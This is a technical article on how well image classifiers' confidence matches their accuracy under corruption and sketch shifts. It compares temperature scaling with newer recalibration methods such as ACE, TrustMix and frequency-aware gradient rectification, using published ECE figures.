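Here is an invented network with $u = 8$. Accuracy and confidence are percentages.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
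| Accuracy | 86 | 80 | 75 | 68 | 57 | 44 |
| Mean raw confidence | 78 | 74 | 71 | 67 | 60 | 50 |
| Raw ECE | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean confidence after scaling | 86 | 82 | 79 | 75 | 68 | 58 |
| ECE after scaling | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

Judged by ECE, the raw network is almost perfectly calibrated at severity 3, and temperature scaling makes it much worse, even though the scaled network is better calibrated on clean images. This happens because the raw network starts out underconfident and becomes overconfident as corruption increases, so its ECE falls before rising again.

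The formula simplifies how real networks behave, because most are overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and a temperature does not add the same amount of confidence at every severity. It still matches the direction of the published results. Scaling hurt EVA's calibration more at severity 5 than at severity 4, as expected while $d$ is growing. For ConvNeXt, with a $u$ of about 9.4, temperature scaling should keep helping until corruption has raised its relative confidence by about 4.7 points. For a network with less initial underconfidence, scaling would stop helping after a smaller rise.

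Hekler and colleagues also tested a milder shift using ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. Calibrators fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE there too, but mostly helped the ResNet and the ViT.

### Robustness or coincidence

A falling raw ECE is weak evidence that a network is robust. For example, blur might raise an older network's overconfidence from 4 to 12 points and shrink a newer network's underconfidence from 9 points to 1. ECE would triple for the older network and fall almost to zero for the newer one, even though confidence tracked accuracy equally badly in both, rising by 8 points relative to it.

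Here, $d$ measures robustness. It is the difference between two gaps, mean confidence minus accuracy on clean images and the same quantity on corrupted images. If a network's confidence changes about as much as its accuracy, $d$ is near zero, however well calibrated the network is on clean images. The clean-fitted ECE also indicates robustness better than the raw ECE, because fitting the temperature removes most of the initial error that could offset the effect of the shift.

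By that standard, the newer networks seem to have some robustness of their own. Hekler and colleagues report that, after recalibration, these networks kept a lower ECE than the older ones even on severely shifted photographs. The result on severe shift is weak evidence, though. It comes from ImageNet-A, whose makers selected its 7,500 photographs because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so a ResNet-50 is guaranteed to do badly on it. The comparison on ImageNet-V2 is fairer.

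The 2021 results are also easier to interpret as robustness, because the best vision transformers were well calibrated to begin with. Offsetting errors therefore probably explain why the raw ECE of ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT falls, but they do not explain every difference between newer networks and a 2019 ResNet.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for uses that need reliable calibration, with temperature scaling to fix its underconfidence on clean images. This is sensible if most images will be clean. But temperature scaling also removes the underconfidence that helped calibration under corruption. Because no single temperature is right for both clean and strongly corrupted images, a user who expects strong corruption has to choose between them. The advice also depends on the data. When the researchers fine-tuned the same designs on skin images, ECE rose with classification error again,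 even for ConvNeXt and BEiT.

A low ECE that comes from offsetting errors is more useful when image conditions are steady. If a camera always produces images of about severity 3, the invented network's raw confidence will work well. If severity varies from image to image, predictions made with a confidence of 0.75 will be right more than 75% of the time at severity 1 and less than 75% of the time at severity 5.

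### What may make networks underconfident

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation (measures against overfitting) as possible causes of the underconfidence. They did not try to determine which is responsible, noting that separating them would take large-scale training runs. Three common training choices are plausible causes because each trains the network on labels that are less than certain.

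Label smoothing moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the true class to all $K$ classes equally. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001 instead of 1. A network that minimises the loss perfectly on such labels does not output the true probability $p$ of its top class. It outputs

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

so its underconfidence is $\varepsilon\,(p - 1/K)$. At ConvNeXt's accuracy of 86.2%, this comes to 8.6 points, close to the 9.4 that Hekler and colleagues measured. Label smoothing of 0.1, a common setting, would therefore be enough to produce nearly all of ConvNeXt's error. The match is not proof, because real networks don't minimise the loss perfectly and other parts of the recipe also affect confidence. For a network with the ViT's accuracy, the same calculation gives 8.2 points, more than twice the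 ViT's actual ECE, so either its training used less smoothing or overfitting cancelled some of the effect.

In the formula, the underconfidence is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks when images become harder to classify. Suppose corruption lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 40% and the network's confidence follows the drop perfectly, apart from the effect of smoothing. Its ECE falls from 8.6 points to 4.0 without any overconfidence offsetting the underconfidence. Some of the improvement in the newer networks could come from this shrinkage rather than from robustness or from two errors cancelling.

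*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that label smoothing also uses the same constant for every image, however much annotators disagree about the label. It moves the same share of the target probability away from the labelled class for a clear photograph of a zebra as for a blurred shape that might be one of several animals.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, so the network sees few targets near 1. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the blends are. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) found that large values of $\alpha$ tend to make predictions underconfident and can raise the ECE. The experiment used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for networks trained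 on ImageNet.

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher network. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.80 to images that it always gets right, a student that copies it perfectly will be underconfident by 20 points on those images. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent learned from a teacher in roughly this way, which may explain why it was already underconfident in 2021.

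All three techniques have a record of improving calibration, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* describes them as doing so. They can also cause underconfidence, because they all lower confidence, which helps a network that would otherwise be overconfident but harms one that is already calibrated. Combining several of them with enough data to prevent overfitting can easily lower confidence too much. A test would be to train one architecture several times on the same data, adding one technique at a time, and record mean confidence and accuracy at each severity.

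### Measurements from 2026

The most direct recent check comes from Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*. They tested a ViT-B/16 on clean ImageNet images and at severity 5, and a WideResNet, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. They fitted every calibrator on clean images. The ECE in points was:

| Network | Confidence | Clean | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
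| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Raw | 6.3 | 28.8 |
| | Temperature scaling | 4.1 | 22.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Raw | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| | Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 |

The WideResNet matches the 2019 result, in that its calibration error grows several times over and temperature scaling removes a small part of it. The ViT matches the 2025 result for newer networks. Its raw ECE halves at severity 5, the strongest corruption, and temperature scaling more than triples it. The margins of error on these two ECE figures are 0.2 and 0.6 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

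The ViT was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. The table does not show the direction of the ViT's errors, but if it had been overconfident on clean images, scaling would have lowered its confidence, which should have helped under corruption. Scaling did harm instead.

The harm from temperature scaling barely shows in the negative log-likelihood. At severity 5, the ViT scored 3.25 with raw confidence and 3.27 with temperature scaling, a difference within the margin of error. Negative log-likelihood depends on the probability of the true class, which is usually not the predicted class on images this badly damaged. It can therefore stay nearly the same while confidence in the predicted class becomes much less reliable.

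The raw figure of 2.8 points also needs care. Guo, Tao and colleagues report an almost identical raw ECE for a ViT-B/16 on clean images, 5.6 points, but 8.3 at severity 5. The two studies may have used differently trained networks or combined the corruptions differently. If Ziomek and colleagues pooled all the images, opposite errors on different corruptions could have cancelled and lowered their figure further.

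These results show that an architecture's name is a poor guide to its calibration. Hekler and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16, which belonged to their older group, generally gained from temperature scaling under shift, but a ViT-B/16 tested by Ziomek and colleagues lost 7.3 points from it. The two networks share a design, so the difference must come from their training, the test or both.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report related evidence from two versions of ViT-B/16 that were fine-tuned differently. They studied ranking, meaning how reliably a network's confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Adding a second signal improved the ranking by 0.42 percentage points in the version whose confidence ranked predictions less well, and by 0.08 in the other. Good ranking does not imply good calibration, since a network can rank its predictions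 perfectly and still be 20 points overconfident on all of them. But the comparison shows that fine-tuning alone can change how informative an architecture's confidence is.

Newer networks that start out well calibrated show what happens without any underconfidence to offset the shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several on satellite images with three kinds of corruption: cloud and shadow, sensor noise, and motion blur. Averaged over four datasets, the ECE was:

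| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE | ECE at severity 5, lowest to highest of the three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 | 2.4 | 10, 39, 53 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 12, 35, 58 |
| DINOv3-Sat | 87.7 | 2.5 | 33, 50, 77 |

DINOv3-Sat, a version of a recent vision model made for satellite images, was the most accurate of the three on clean images and the worst calibrated on corrupted ones. Its ECE of 77 points implies an accuracy of at most 23% if all the miscalibration is overconfidence. The corruptions differ from those in ImageNet-C, and a severity of 5 may not mean the same amount of damage, so these figures are not comparable with those above. They do show that a recent network that is accurate on clean images can still be badly calibrated on corrupted ones.

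## Recalibrating for corruptions that have not been seen

People who deploy a classifier seldom know which corruptions its images will have. A temperature fitted on clean images calibrates poorly on new corruptions because it applies the same correction to every image, however damaged. Researchers have tried six ways to improve calibration without labelled images from the test shift, though some use data closer to the test images than that description suggests.

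| Idea | Data needed besides clean labelled images | Contact with the test corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the fitting images | None | The test includes similar noise |
| Blend an easy and a hard calibrator | A batch of unlabelled test images | Uses the batch's average confidence |
| Learn from several known corruptions | Labelled images with each known corruption | Same corruption types at other severities |
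| Set each temperature from the image's energy | A few thousand unrelated images | None |
| Fall back to a cautious prediction | Some of the training images | None |
| Change the training | The full training set and time to retrain | One step resembles JPEG compression, a test corruption |

Papers on these ideas use different networks, bins and lists of corruptions, so their ECE figures can't be compared across papers. Each figure can usefully be compared with the one for temperature scaling in the same paper.

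### Adding noise to the fitting images

In 2021, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed fitting ordinary calibrators on noisy copies of the validation images. They keep each image's label and add Gaussian noise at a strength drawn at random from ten levels, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps from its clean value to chance. A network that is right on 76% of clean images would therefore be right on roughly 38% of the fitting set, so the fitted temperature suits images of about that difficulty.

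The table gives their results for temperature scaling on ImageNet-C, with ECE in points averaged over the corruptions.

| Network | Raw | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Xception | 20.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
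| MobileNetV2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

Fitting temperature scaling on noisy images doubled the ECE of VGG19 and made no real difference to the ResNet-50. Tomani and colleagues' claim that fitting on noisy images beat the baseline calibrators for every architecture is therefore wrong for temperature scaling. MobileNetV2 did best with no recalibration, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images more than doubled its ECE. Later studies found the same harm in networks that are underconfident on clean images.

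Noise helped isotonic regression much more. This calibrator maps confidence to accuracy with a step function that never decreases. For the ResNet-50, its ECE was 14.2 points when fitted on clean images and 3.7 when fitted on noisy ones. But the clean-fitted version was worse than the raw network, so most of that gain came from removing error the calibrator itself had added. The noise-fitted version's ECE was 1.2 points lower than that of temperature scaling fitted on clean images.

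The drawback of fitting on noise appears on clean images, where temperature scaling left the ECE about as high as with raw confidence. Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all images, so fitting on noise only shifts the compromise towards badly damaged ones. Isotonic regression can correct some confidence levels more than others, and in this study it stayed about as well calibrated on clean images as the standard calibrators.

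The way Tomani and colleagues computed the ECE probably favours their method. For each corruption, they pooled images from all severity levels, so underconfidence on mildly corrupted images could cancel overconfidence on severely corrupted ones.

Tomani and colleagues describe the test corruptions as unseen, but the claim is weak for noise. They count 19 types from ImageNet-C, the full list, which includes the Gaussian noise used for fitting. Their chart of individual corruptions omits Gaussian noise but includes shot and impulse noise, which also disturb pixels at random. Fog and blur look nothing like the fitting images, so results on those are better evidence. They also report that the gains on the ResNet-50 were consistent across corruptions, which cannot be true of temperature scaling, since its average did not improve. A fairer summary would give one average for the noise family and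 another for the other corruptions.

### Blending an easy and a hard calibrator

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, argue that a calibrator fitted on clean images fails because those images are too easy. Their method, ACE, makes a hard fitting set without altering any image. It keeps every clean validation image that the network misclassifies and adds one correctly classified image for every ten of those. For a ResNet-152, this selected 5,885 of 25,000 images and lowered the network's accuracy on the fitting set from 79% to 9%.

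ACE then fits one calibrator on the full clean set and another on the hard set, and blends their logits:

$$z = w\,z_{\text{easy}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the test images}}{\text{mean confidence on the clean images}}.$$

With temperature scaling, this is the same as using a single temperature given by

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{w}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-w}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

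Suppose the two temperatures are 1.2 and 3.0, and mean confidence falls from 0.80 on clean images to 0.56 on the test images. Then $w$ is 0.7 and the blended temperature is about 1.46.

ACE needs test images but not their labels, because $w$ depends on the classifier's average confidence on them. Zou and colleagues found that batches of 64 images were enough. The method suits a camera that sends a steady stream of similarly damaged pictures, but not single images. It also doesn't suit batches that mix clean and damaged images, since every image in a batch gets the same temperature.

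Average confidence is also an awkward signal because shift makes confidence itself unreliable. If a corruption halved the accuracy but left average confidence at 0.80, $w$ would stay at 1 and ACE would change nothing. Zou and colleagues found that the formula's weight was close to optimal for mild shifts but further from it for very hard test sets.

They also compared ACE with fitting on noisy images, using the same ResNet-152 and a separate ECE for each severity of ImageNet-C:

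| Calibrator | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| Temperature, clean-fitted | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Temperature, fitted on noise | 9.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Temperature, ACE | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Spline, clean-fitted | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Spline, fitted on noise | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
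| Spline, ACE | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Fitting the temperature on noise helps only at severity 5. Over the five severities, the noise-fitted temperature has an average ECE of 7.2 points, against 4.4 for the clean-fitted one. In the 2021 results for a ResNet-152, the noise-fitted temperature did slightly better, but those results pooled the severities, so errors at different severities could cancel. The two studies may have used differently trained networks, but pooling could easily explain much of the reversal. The spline did no better here, so a flexible calibrator does not always avoid the higher error on mild corruptions.

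ACE does better, with an average ECE of 3.3 points for temperature scaling. In Zou and colleagues' results, it lowers ECE by 3.4 points at severity 5 but raises it slightly at severities 1 and 2, although they write that it improves both calibrators at every severity. On clean images, the weight was 0.994 and the ECE hardly moved from about 2.0 points.

The hard set is a crude approximation of corrupted images. Removing right answers at random lowers the odds of being right by the same factor at every confidence level. At a confidence level where the ResNet-152 is right on 90% of clean photographs, it is right on only about 20% of those left in the hard set. Blur or snow may not lower accuracy in this pattern, and the main reason to accept the approximation is the good results on ImageNet-C.

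### Learning from several known corruptions

Someone who has labelled images with several kinds of damage can learn to recognise damage and choose a temperature to match. Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), do this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ on the labelled images from each known set $k$, such as clean photographs or mild fog.
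2. Take the network's features $\phi(x)$ for every one of those images, which are the numbers in its last layer before the logits, and fit a linear rule that predicts the temperature of the image's set:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\phi(x_{i,k}) \cdot \theta - T_k\bigr)^2.$$

3. Give each new image the temperature $\phi(x) \cdot \hat\theta$.

The rule can predict a temperature for a single new image without its label or corruption type. Because all images in a set share one target temperature, the rule learns what kind of corruption an image has, but not how hard that image is. The formula does not force the predicted temperature to be positive, so a very unusual image could in principle get a meaningless value.

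In the main ImageNet-C experiment, the known sets were the clean photographs and all 15 corruptions at severities 1 and 5. The test used severities 2, 3 and 4 of the same 15 corruptions. ECE in points was:

| Network | Raw | One temperature | Multi-domain temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| BiT (a ResNet-50) | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| ViT-Base | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

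The method gave a lower calibration error than a single temperature on all four networks, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Yu and colleagues used 100 bins. With that many, even a perfectly calibrated network with evenly spread confidences would score about 1.4 points on 50,000 images, so the true differences may be somewhat larger. The gain is clearer in a simpler measure, the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which for the ResNet-50 fell from 4.0 points with a single temperature to 1.7 with the method.

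These corruptions were not really unseen. For example, the rule was tested on fog at severity 3 after being fitted on labelled images of fog at severities 1 and 5. Yu and colleagues also describe splitting ImageNet-C by corruption type, which is a stricter test because it shows whether a rule learned from noise and blur works on snow. Their test sets also included every photograph, even though half of the photographs in each known set had been used for fitting. That overlap probably matters much less than the shared corruption types, because the rule is linear and was fitted on some 775,000 images.

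The single temperature in the table was also not fitted to clean images alone. Yu and colleagues took the calibration images from the known sets, which include corrupted ones, so the baseline appears to be one temperature fitted to the whole mixture. The table therefore shows the benefit of varying the temperature from image to image, but not the combined gain over calibrating with only clean images, which could be larger. It is also unclear whether calibration gets worse on clean photographs, because the published average for known sets combines them with 30 corrupted sets.

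Yu and colleagues prove a bound that makes the method's limits explicit. In simplified form, the calibrator's error on a new set is at most

$$\text{average error on the known sets} + \text{distance from the new set to the nearest mixture of known sets} + \text{a remainder}.$$

Fitting well on known corruptions makes the first term small. The second term can be large for a corruption unlike any of them, and no one can measure it before that corruption occurs. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore class both this method and adding noise as relying on real or simulated knowledge of the target.

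### Setting a temperature from the energy

A different approach looks for signs of trouble in each image's own logits. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, set a temperature for each image, as SMART does, but they base it on the image's energy instead of its margin:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 have an energy of −4.17. Lowering all three by 2 raises the energy to −2.17 but leaves the confidence at 0.84. Networks tend to produce large logits, and so low energies, for images like those in their training data. A higher energy therefore suggests that an image is unlike them, even when the confidence is unchanged. But energy doesn't depend on which class has which logit, so noise that only swaps the top two logits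 leaves it unchanged.

Kim and Kwon start from a clean-fitted temperature $T_0$ and adjust it:

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x)).$$

$P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ are bell curves fitted to the energies of correctly and incorrectly classified images. The temperature falls when an image's energy is typical of correct classifications and rises when it is typical of incorrect ones. The two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, are chosen to minimise the squared error of the class probabilities.

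For ImageNet, the fitting data were 12,500 clean photographs and 3,500 unrelated images, either close-ups of textures or pictures of house numbers. Any prediction on an unrelated image counts as wrong, since the image belongs to none of the network's classes. Neither kind of data imitates a corruption in ImageNet-C, so the fitting used nothing from the test shift, as claimed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* also found that calibrators fitted with some unrelated images were the most robust under shift.

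The gain on ImageNet-C was small. Averaged over clean images and all five severities of 19 corruptions, the ECE of a DenseNet-201 fell from 5.5 points with temperature scaling to 4.9, and that of a ResNet-18 from 5.6 to 5.3. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and very small images, the method had halved the ECE of a DenseNet-201, from 9.3 points to 4.5, so results there are evidently a poor guide to ImageNet. Kim and Kwon show that the method keeps its benefit on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the ImageNet averages combine clean and corrupted images, so they do not show whether the same is true on ImageNet.

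They also report a narrow win over density-aware calibration (DAC), a 2023 method from Tomani's group. DAC uses several layers of the network and raises the temperature when few training images have similar features. On ImageNet-C, the energy method had an ECE of 5.0 points, and the best combination of DAC with an older calibrator had 5.1. This is effectively a tie, and the comparison is doubtful because the older calibrator, an ensemble form of temperature scaling, has an ECE of 7.3 points without DAC here but 5.5 in the main results for the same network. Leaving the clean images out of the average could not explain the increase, because the clean images would need a negative ECE.

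A drawback of the bell curves is that both fall to zero for energies far from any in the fitting data, which returns $T(x)$ to $T_0$. An image stranger than the textures would then get the same temperature as an ordinary photograph.

### Falling back towards caution

Ziomek and colleagues' method, TrustMix, rules out that behaviour by design. It gives an image's own logits less weight the further the image lies from the training data, until the prediction depends only on a cautious default.

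It measures the distance from the mean features $\mu$ of the training images, scaled by how much those features usually vary together (their covariance $\Sigma$):

$$D(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu).$$

In deep networks, TrustMix averages this distance over several layers. For ImageNet, 1% of the training images was enough to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A small neural network $g$ then converts the distance into a weight between 0 and 1:

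$$t(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g(D(x))}}.$$

All connection weights in $g$ are positive, so $t$ never rises as the distance grows, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that $t$ approaches zero.

For each class, the default is the mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$ of that class's logit over the training images. TrustMix blends the image's logit $z$ with this default and then shrinks the result according to how uncertain the blend is:

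$$m = t\,(az+b) + (1-t)\,m_0,$$

$$v = t\,s^2 + (1-t)\,v_0 + t(1-t)\,(az+b-m_0)^2,$$

$$\text{new logit} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2 v/8}}.$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $s$ are fitted along with $g$. For example, suppose an image has logits of 4, 2 and 1, with $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $s = 0$, and a default mean of 0 and variance of 4 for every class. With full weight on the image, the confidence is 0.84. With $t = 0.5$, the new logits are about 0.69, 0.46 and 0.26, and the confidence falls to 0.41.

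Fitting requires only clean labelled images. The network tends to do worse on the more unusual clean photographs, so $g$ can learn from them how quickly to reduce the weight. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual photographs from the fitting set, performance under shift fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The method still has to extrapolate, because no clean photograph is as far from the training data as the worst corrupted ones.

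Ziomek and colleagues fitted each calibrator on half of the ImageNet validation photographs. They tested it on the other half, first clean and then with one randomly chosen corruption per photograph at severity 5. ECE in points was:

| Calibrator | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, severity 5 | ResNet-152, clean | ResNet-152, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | 5.8 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 4.0 |
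| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| DAC | 3.7 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| Order-preserving network | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| TrustMix | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

At severity 5, TrustMix beats temperature scaling fitted on clean images by 8 points on the ViT and 11 on the ResNet, and it also does better on clean images. No other method in this section improves as much without doing worse on clean images. DAC, which seemed to match the energy method in 2024, improves much less.

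On corrupted images, the ResNet-152's raw confidence is better calibrated than TrustMix, with an ECE of 4.0 points against 6.9. The margin of error for TrustMix is 2.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ziomek and colleagues nevertheless write that TrustMix was the best or tied for the best in every setting. The ResNet's raw ECE falls from 13.2 points on clean images to 4.0 under corruption, which suggests that the model was underconfident and that this happened to offset the effect of the shift. For the ResNet-152 that Zou and colleagues tested, raw ECE instead rose steadily with severity. Tests of a new calibrator should therefore report both raw confidence and temperature scaling, because either can be the stronger baseline.

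TrustMix's gain seems to come at least as much from its elaborate adjustment of the logits as from its fallback to caution. The order-preserving network in the table is a flexible calibrator that never changes the ranking of the classes. It uses no distance from the training data, yet it achieves more than three-quarters of TrustMix's improvement over temperature scaling on both networks. Ziomek and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the fallback, which blends the class probabilities directly with equal probabilities for all classes. On the ViT, it did no better than temperature scaling, with 10.4 points at severity 5.

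The choice of distance matters for some networks. Replacing the distance with an energy score barely changed the ViT's result but raised the ResNet's ECE at severity 5 from 6.9 to 10.3 points.

The test also pools all the corruptions, so the ECE for snow or noise alone could be higher. TrustMix shrinks each logit by a different amount, which can change the predicted class, so a full comparison would also include accuracy. Under corruption, TrustMix did not improve on temperature scaling in negative log-likelihood, which also reflects accuracy. The values were 3.28 for TrustMix and 3.27 for temperature scaling on the ViT, and 3.67 and 3.61 on the ResNet.

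### Changing the training

The remaining approach changes the network itself. Zhang and colleagues believe that corruptions mostly alter fine detail, and that networks become overconfident because they rely on it. Their method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, removes fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes.

At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the method filters a random 5% of the images. It cuts each of these images into 8×8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns more heavily, so many of them disappear.

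Filtering alone makes the network underconfident on clean images. The second part of the method tries to prevent this during training. At each step, it computes two gradients, which describe how the two losses change with the network's weights. One, $g_{\text{main}}$, comes from the classification loss on all the images. The other, $g_{\text{cal}}$, comes from a smoothed ECE on the unfiltered images. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if the two gradients point in conflicting directions, a step that improves classification makes calibration worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

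$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{cal}} \quad \text{if } g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}} < 0.$$

For example, gradients of (3, −1) and (0, 2) conflict, and the method replaces the first with (3, 0). Zhang and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the new direction does not noticeably raise the smoothed ECE. The guarantee covers only the training images, most of which a well-trained network already classifies correctly, so calibration on new clean images must be tested separately.

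In an experiment with a ResNet-50, combining filtering with the gradient correction gave a lower ECE than using either alone. Filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5 points on clean CIFAR-10 and 9.8 on its corrupted version. The gradient correction alone gave 2.2 and 18.6, and the two together gave 0.7 and 6.8.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet-C. Their corrupted datasets were CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, the last of which has 200 classes and images only 64 pixels wide. For a DenseNet-121, ECE in points, averaged over 15 corruptions and five severities, was:

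| Training and calibration | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, raw | 23.5 | 41.2 | 25.8 |
| Standard training, temperature scaling | 17.2 | 13.3 | 36.2 |
| Mixup, raw | 14.8 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| AugMix, temperature scaling | 8.5 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Gradient rectification, raw | 9.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gradient rectification, temperature scaling | 9.9 | 7.6 | 11.2 |

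The method clearly beats standard training with temperature scaling, but the margin on Tiny-ImageNet-C is misleading. The fitted temperature also raised the baseline's ECE on clean images from 8.3 to 15.0 points, so the fit was faulty.

AugMix, an older technique that trains on blends of several altered copies of each image, comes closer to gradient rectification. With temperature scaling, its calibration error is within about one percentage point of gradient rectification's on all three datasets. It is about 7 points more accurate on the two CIFAR datasets but about 10 points less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

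On clean images, the DenseNet's raw ECE after the new training was 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than standard training achieved with temperature scaling. Training took about 18% longer. Retraining only the last layer of an already trained network takes less compute and gave similar results, which makes the method more practical for large models.

The exact figures may not be stable. In a separate check of batch sizes, the default size gave an ECE of 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, above the 9.0 for the DenseNet and the 6.8 for the ResNet-50.

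Zhang and colleagues call the method target-agnostic, and it uses no images from the test sets. But its filter rounds the wave patterns with the standard tables for JPEG compression, which is one of the 15 test corruptions. Like the filter, the four kinds of blur remove fine detail, so they also resemble the filtered images more than snow or fog does. Separate results for noise, weather and contrast would be the best evidence that the network can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

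## Sketches: a larger shift, with and without unlabelled target images

Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs lose much of their accuracy on sketches, but their confidence falls much less. Before calibration, those trained in the usual way have an ECE of about 14 to 31 points on sketches. Someone without labelled sketches can fit a calibrator on photographs alone or on photographs and unlabelled sketches.

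### Raw confidence across architectures

The figures in this table come from tests on all 1,000 classes, before any recalibration.

| Networks | Training | Raw ECE on sketches | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VGG16, DenseNet-201, WideResNet | Standard published weights | 21.9 to 30.6 | Kim and Kwon |
| Two convolutional networks, three transformers | Ordinary ImageNet training | 14.2 to 24.6 | Guo, Tao and colleagues |
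| ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, ViT-L | Adam optimiser, 100 epochs | 55.8 to 69.1 | Dong and colleagues |
| ViT-L | CLIP first, then ImageNet | 3.9 | Xiong and colleagues |

Among the convolutional networks that Kim and Kwon tested, the small ResNet-18 had the lowest error on sketches, at 21.9 points, while DenseNet-201 had 28.1. On ImageNet-C, DenseNet-201's error had been slightly lower than ResNet-18's, so errors on corrupted photographs are a poor guide to errors on sketches.

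Swin-B, a transformer trained only on labelled images, had the highest error that Guo, Tao and colleagues report, so not all such transformers did better than convolutional networks. The CLIP model had by far the lowest error in the table, although the web images it was trained on probably included many drawings.

### Why the published raw errors differ so much

Two papers from 2026 report very different calibration errors for raw confidence on sketches. Dong and colleagues report 64.3 points for a ResNet-152, 69.1 for a DenseNet-161 and 55.8 for a ViT-L, while Guo, Tao and colleagues report 14 to 25 points. The difference could come from the metric, the networks or the training.

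The metric cannot explain the difference, because both papers use the ordinary top-class ECE. The number of bins doesn't matter either if a network is overconfident in every bin, because its ECE then equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy.

The choice of networks does not explain much either. DenseNet-201 has more layers than DenseNet-161 but less than half its error. The errors of the two ViT-L networks in the table differ by a factor of 14, although the networks share a basic design.

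That leaves training as the most likely cause. Dong and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 for 100 epochs, in batches of 100 images. They list none of the usual measures against overfitting, such as random cropping. According to the 2017 explanation of overconfidence, a network that overfits can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence.

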